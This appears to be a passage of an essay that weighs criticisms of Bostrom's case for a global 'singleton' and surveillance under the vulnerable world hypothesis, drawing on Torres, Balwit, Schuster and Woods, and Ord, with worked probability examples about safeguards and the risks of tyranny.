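Balwit and Torres disagree about how far Bostrom accepts the ethics behind the argument. Torres quoted him as writing that priorities "number one, two, three and four" should be to reduce existential risk. Balwit pointed out that the sentence begins "For standard utilitarians", who think we should maximize total well-being. She added that Bostrom is not even a consequentialist, someone who judges actions entirely by their results. Torres replied that the argument for longtermism depends largely on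 utilitarianism, whatever Bostrom himself believes.

Torres is entitled to criticize a view whether or not Bostrom holds it, but the missing words matter for deciding what Bostrom is committed to. A philosopher can work out what utilitarians should do without being bound by the answer, just as an atheist can work out what Christians should do. Even a utilitarian would not be committed to a singleton without the second premise.

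Balwit also includes global totalitarianism and the permanent establishment of a harmful ideology among the risks that longtermists study. Torres replied that longtermism is itself a harmful ideology. If so, a singleton run by longtermists could be a bad one. Longtermists who admit they might be wrong about ethics therefore have another reason to hesitate before giving anyone so much power, even people who agree with them.

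Part of the argument holds. If Bostrom became convinced that the risks were high, that only a singleton could reduce them enough, and that people could create a good one safely, he would have a very strong reason to support it. Unlike some opponents of world government, he could not rule it out in advance as an attack on national independence.

### Does talk of coordination hide political disagreement?

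Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to how Bostrom describes the problem. In *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, they criticize attempts to "solve" existential risk once and for all, which they think would in effect abolish politics. In their view, no system will ever get everyone to agree. They follow the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who held that people will always be a danger to one another, and that the way to reduce this danger is to build durable public institutions and pursue shared goals.

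Schuster and Woods quote Bostrom's remark that even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". From such a distance, humanity looks like a single group with one interest. They argue that this hides the difference between people who are already safe and people who have long lived with the threat of destruction. They also object to his frequent lists of dangers, which they think leave little room for discussion and encourage readers to look to "heroic technocrats".

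Schuster and Woods complain that researchers on existential risk support global governance while avoiding radical political change, and they would like more discussion of collective control over the planet. They don't share Thiel's fear of world politics. Thiel thinks Bostrom would give a world authority too much power, whereas they think Bostrom and others in his field leave out the political struggle over what any such authority should do.

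Their chapter concerns existential risk in general, but the objection also applies to the singleton. Bostrom's main reason for wanting one is that it could solve coordination problems, where cooperation would benefit everyone. In many political conflicts, though, the sides want incompatible things. If two peoples each want sole control of the same city, no arrangement can satisfy both. A singleton could impose a settlement, but at least one side would regard it as a defeat.

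Bostrom's "delinquent" state, which refuses intensive surveillance to protect its citizens' privacy, shows how easily the two kinds of problem are confused. He compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists, but a failed state cannot control its territory, whereas this one has decided that privacy is worth the risk. Its neighbours may be justified in overruling it, because they would share the danger. Calling this "coordination" would still be misleading, because they would be settling a political disagreement by force.

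Schuster and Woods go too far when they describe attempts to solve existential risk once and for all, along with attempts to fix a definition of the human, as "precisely the origin of genocidal logics". People can remove a danger permanently without deciding who counts as human. The smallpox campaign eliminated a disease that had killed hundreds of millions, and the United States and the Soviet Union both helped while remaining rivals. A permanent ban on a particular weapon would be more like that campaign than like a totalitarian attempt to remake humanity.

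Bostrom's best reply is that he does not ask people to agree. One of his examples of a singleton is a democratic republic whose citizens pursue different goals and argue about what the republic should do. In the 2019 paper he lists diverse motives as one of three features that leave the world vulnerable, but he takes that diversity as given and concludes that such a world needs better policing and global governance.

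He also says the vulnerable world hypothesis supports only the power to suppress activities that a very large majority strongly disapproves of, which would not include ordinary political opposition. But this is weak protection for small minorities, and even 1% of the world's population is about 80 million people. Bostrom adds that the majority should include "power-weighted domestic stakeholders", so the views of the powerful would count for more. Weighting by power may be realistic about which policies a state can carry out, but it is unlikely to reassure Schuster and Woods.

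His pluralism therefore answers only part of the objection. A singleton could allow thousands of religions, languages and economic systems, and its citizens could vote on taxes, schools and even most constitutional amendments. But it could not let any group leave. People who opposed having a supreme authority could say so, but they could not act on that view unless the authority agreed to give up its power.

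Schuster and Woods also face a difficulty, because public institutions need some way to stop a person who is about to use a weapon that could kill everyone. The more reliably institutions can do this, the more they will resemble the kind of authority Schuster and Woods distrust. The two can accept a higher risk to keep politics open, and many people would prefer that, but they should then admit that they are making this tradeoff.

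### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

Other critics, including some who study existential risk, want the field to become more democratic. They fear that a small group of people with similar backgrounds may recommend responses that do more harm than good. They want researchers to state their moral assumptions openly, bring in people with different approaches, and give the public more influence over decisions about risk.

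This would help if the members of the current group tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an assumption they all share is wrong. Adding another hundred researchers who share it leaves the chance at 20%. If three groups reached their conclusions independently, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, a majority would be wrong only about 10% of the time. Real groups are never completely independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

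Bostrom has good reason to agree, since he thinks people may be deeply confused about what is valuable. But democratic judgment would itself require global governance. If everyone whom a dangerous technology might kill should have a say in whether to develop it, there must be a way to collect opinions across the world and make the result binding, because a vote in one country would leave out most of the people at risk. The demand for democracy is therefore more relevant to how a global institution should be run than to whether it should exist.

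### Are the benefits argued more carefully than the safeguards?

Bostrom admits that *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* contains "almost nothing about the potential downsides" of stronger policing and global governance, partly because they are well known. He covers the main dangers of surveillance and world government in one paragraph, though he returns to surveillance later.

Bostrom's explanation is a reasonable excuse for saying little about the dangers of a world government, since a paper may concentrate on one side of a question when the other is already well known. A researcher who discovers a new benefit of a drug, for example, doesn't need to describe again all the side effects that doctors already know. But the explanation doesn't excuse saying little about safeguards, because people can know that a world government might become a tyranny without knowing how to prevent it.

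Bostrom gives surveillance more thought than global governance in this respect. In a scenario he calls the "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software looks for suspicious behaviour and alerts an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers how such a system might be used. He estimates that it could cover the world for less than 1% of total output if the price fell to about $140 per person per year.

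He describes several safeguards. The system could blur faces and intimate body parts, and both software and people could monitor the officers. It could require permission from several independent bodies to operate. In one version, a hundred randomly chosen citizens would watch an anonymized recording, and the authorities would see the original only if at least ten of the citizens thought it needed investigation.

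This last safeguard is clever but fragile. Suppose a recording shows something innocent, and each citizen independently has a 5% chance of finding it suspicious. The authorities would see it about 3% of the time. If prejudice raised each citizen's chance to 10%, for example because the person recorded was speaking an unpopular language, the authorities would see it about 55% of the time. A system that protected most people well could still expose a minority to constant investigation.

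Bostrom also considers whether building such a system early might make tyranny less likely, because a government in a crisis might otherwise build a worse one. He gives no figures of his own, but suppose there is a 30% chance that a government would build a system in a crisis, and a 40% chance that this system would lead to tyranny. The risk from waiting is then 12%, so building early with a 10% risk would be safer, provided it prevented the crisis system. If the chance of a crisis system were only 20%, the risk from waiting would be 8% and it would be better to wait. Bostrom calls for further study of how well the safeguards would work.

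The paper offers no comparable design for a global institution. Bostrom does not say who would control any nuclear weapons it kept, how states or voters could remove its leaders, or what would happen if those leaders ignored a court. A description of an institution that could defeat every nation on Earth should include some answer to these questions.

Bostrom is more balanced about the dangers in his other work, but there too he names few institutions that would keep a singleton good. This charge is largely correct. Readers can learn from him why global power might be useful, but they need to look elsewhere for advice on controlling it.

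Bostrom could have presented the 2019 paper as a philosophical thought experiment, without a list of policy implications. Or he could have kept the list and examined how governments have used surveillance in the past, how a global institution might fall into the wrong hands, and what would make either mistake reversible. The paper gives readers who want to act on it much more information for estimating the benefits than the risks.

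### Do later longtermists escape these criticisms?

Some longtermists concede that many criticisms of Bostrom are right, but argue that they do not apply to later work, especially Ord's. They note that Ord's case does not depend on utilitarianism. They also think Bostrom was wrong to worry so much about individuals and small groups, because the main dangers come from states and large companies. If so, watching everyone would bring too little benefit to be justified.

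The claim that states are the main danger is a good argument against mass surveillance but a poor one against world government. If true, it strengthens Bostrom's best reason for global governance, which was that states might have an incentive to use devastating weapons or refuse to give them up. Later writers who reject world government therefore need another way to restrain states, such as the small set of binding constraints that Ord prefers.

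Critics also dispute that Ord's version is so different. Torres includes recent work by Ord and MacAskill in the criticism and calls the long reflection one of the silliest ideas Torres has come across. *Endgame Philosophy* objects that Ord, like Bostrom, treats a "plateauing" of humanity as an existential failure.

Ord's defenders have the better case on this point, because he allows that people might decide, after long reflection, to remain as they are. But this also means he could accept a gentle, democratic world government that permanently gave up advanced technology, if humanity had chosen it freely and with enough thought. He therefore has to base his opposition to world government on the dangers of tyranny and premature lock-in.
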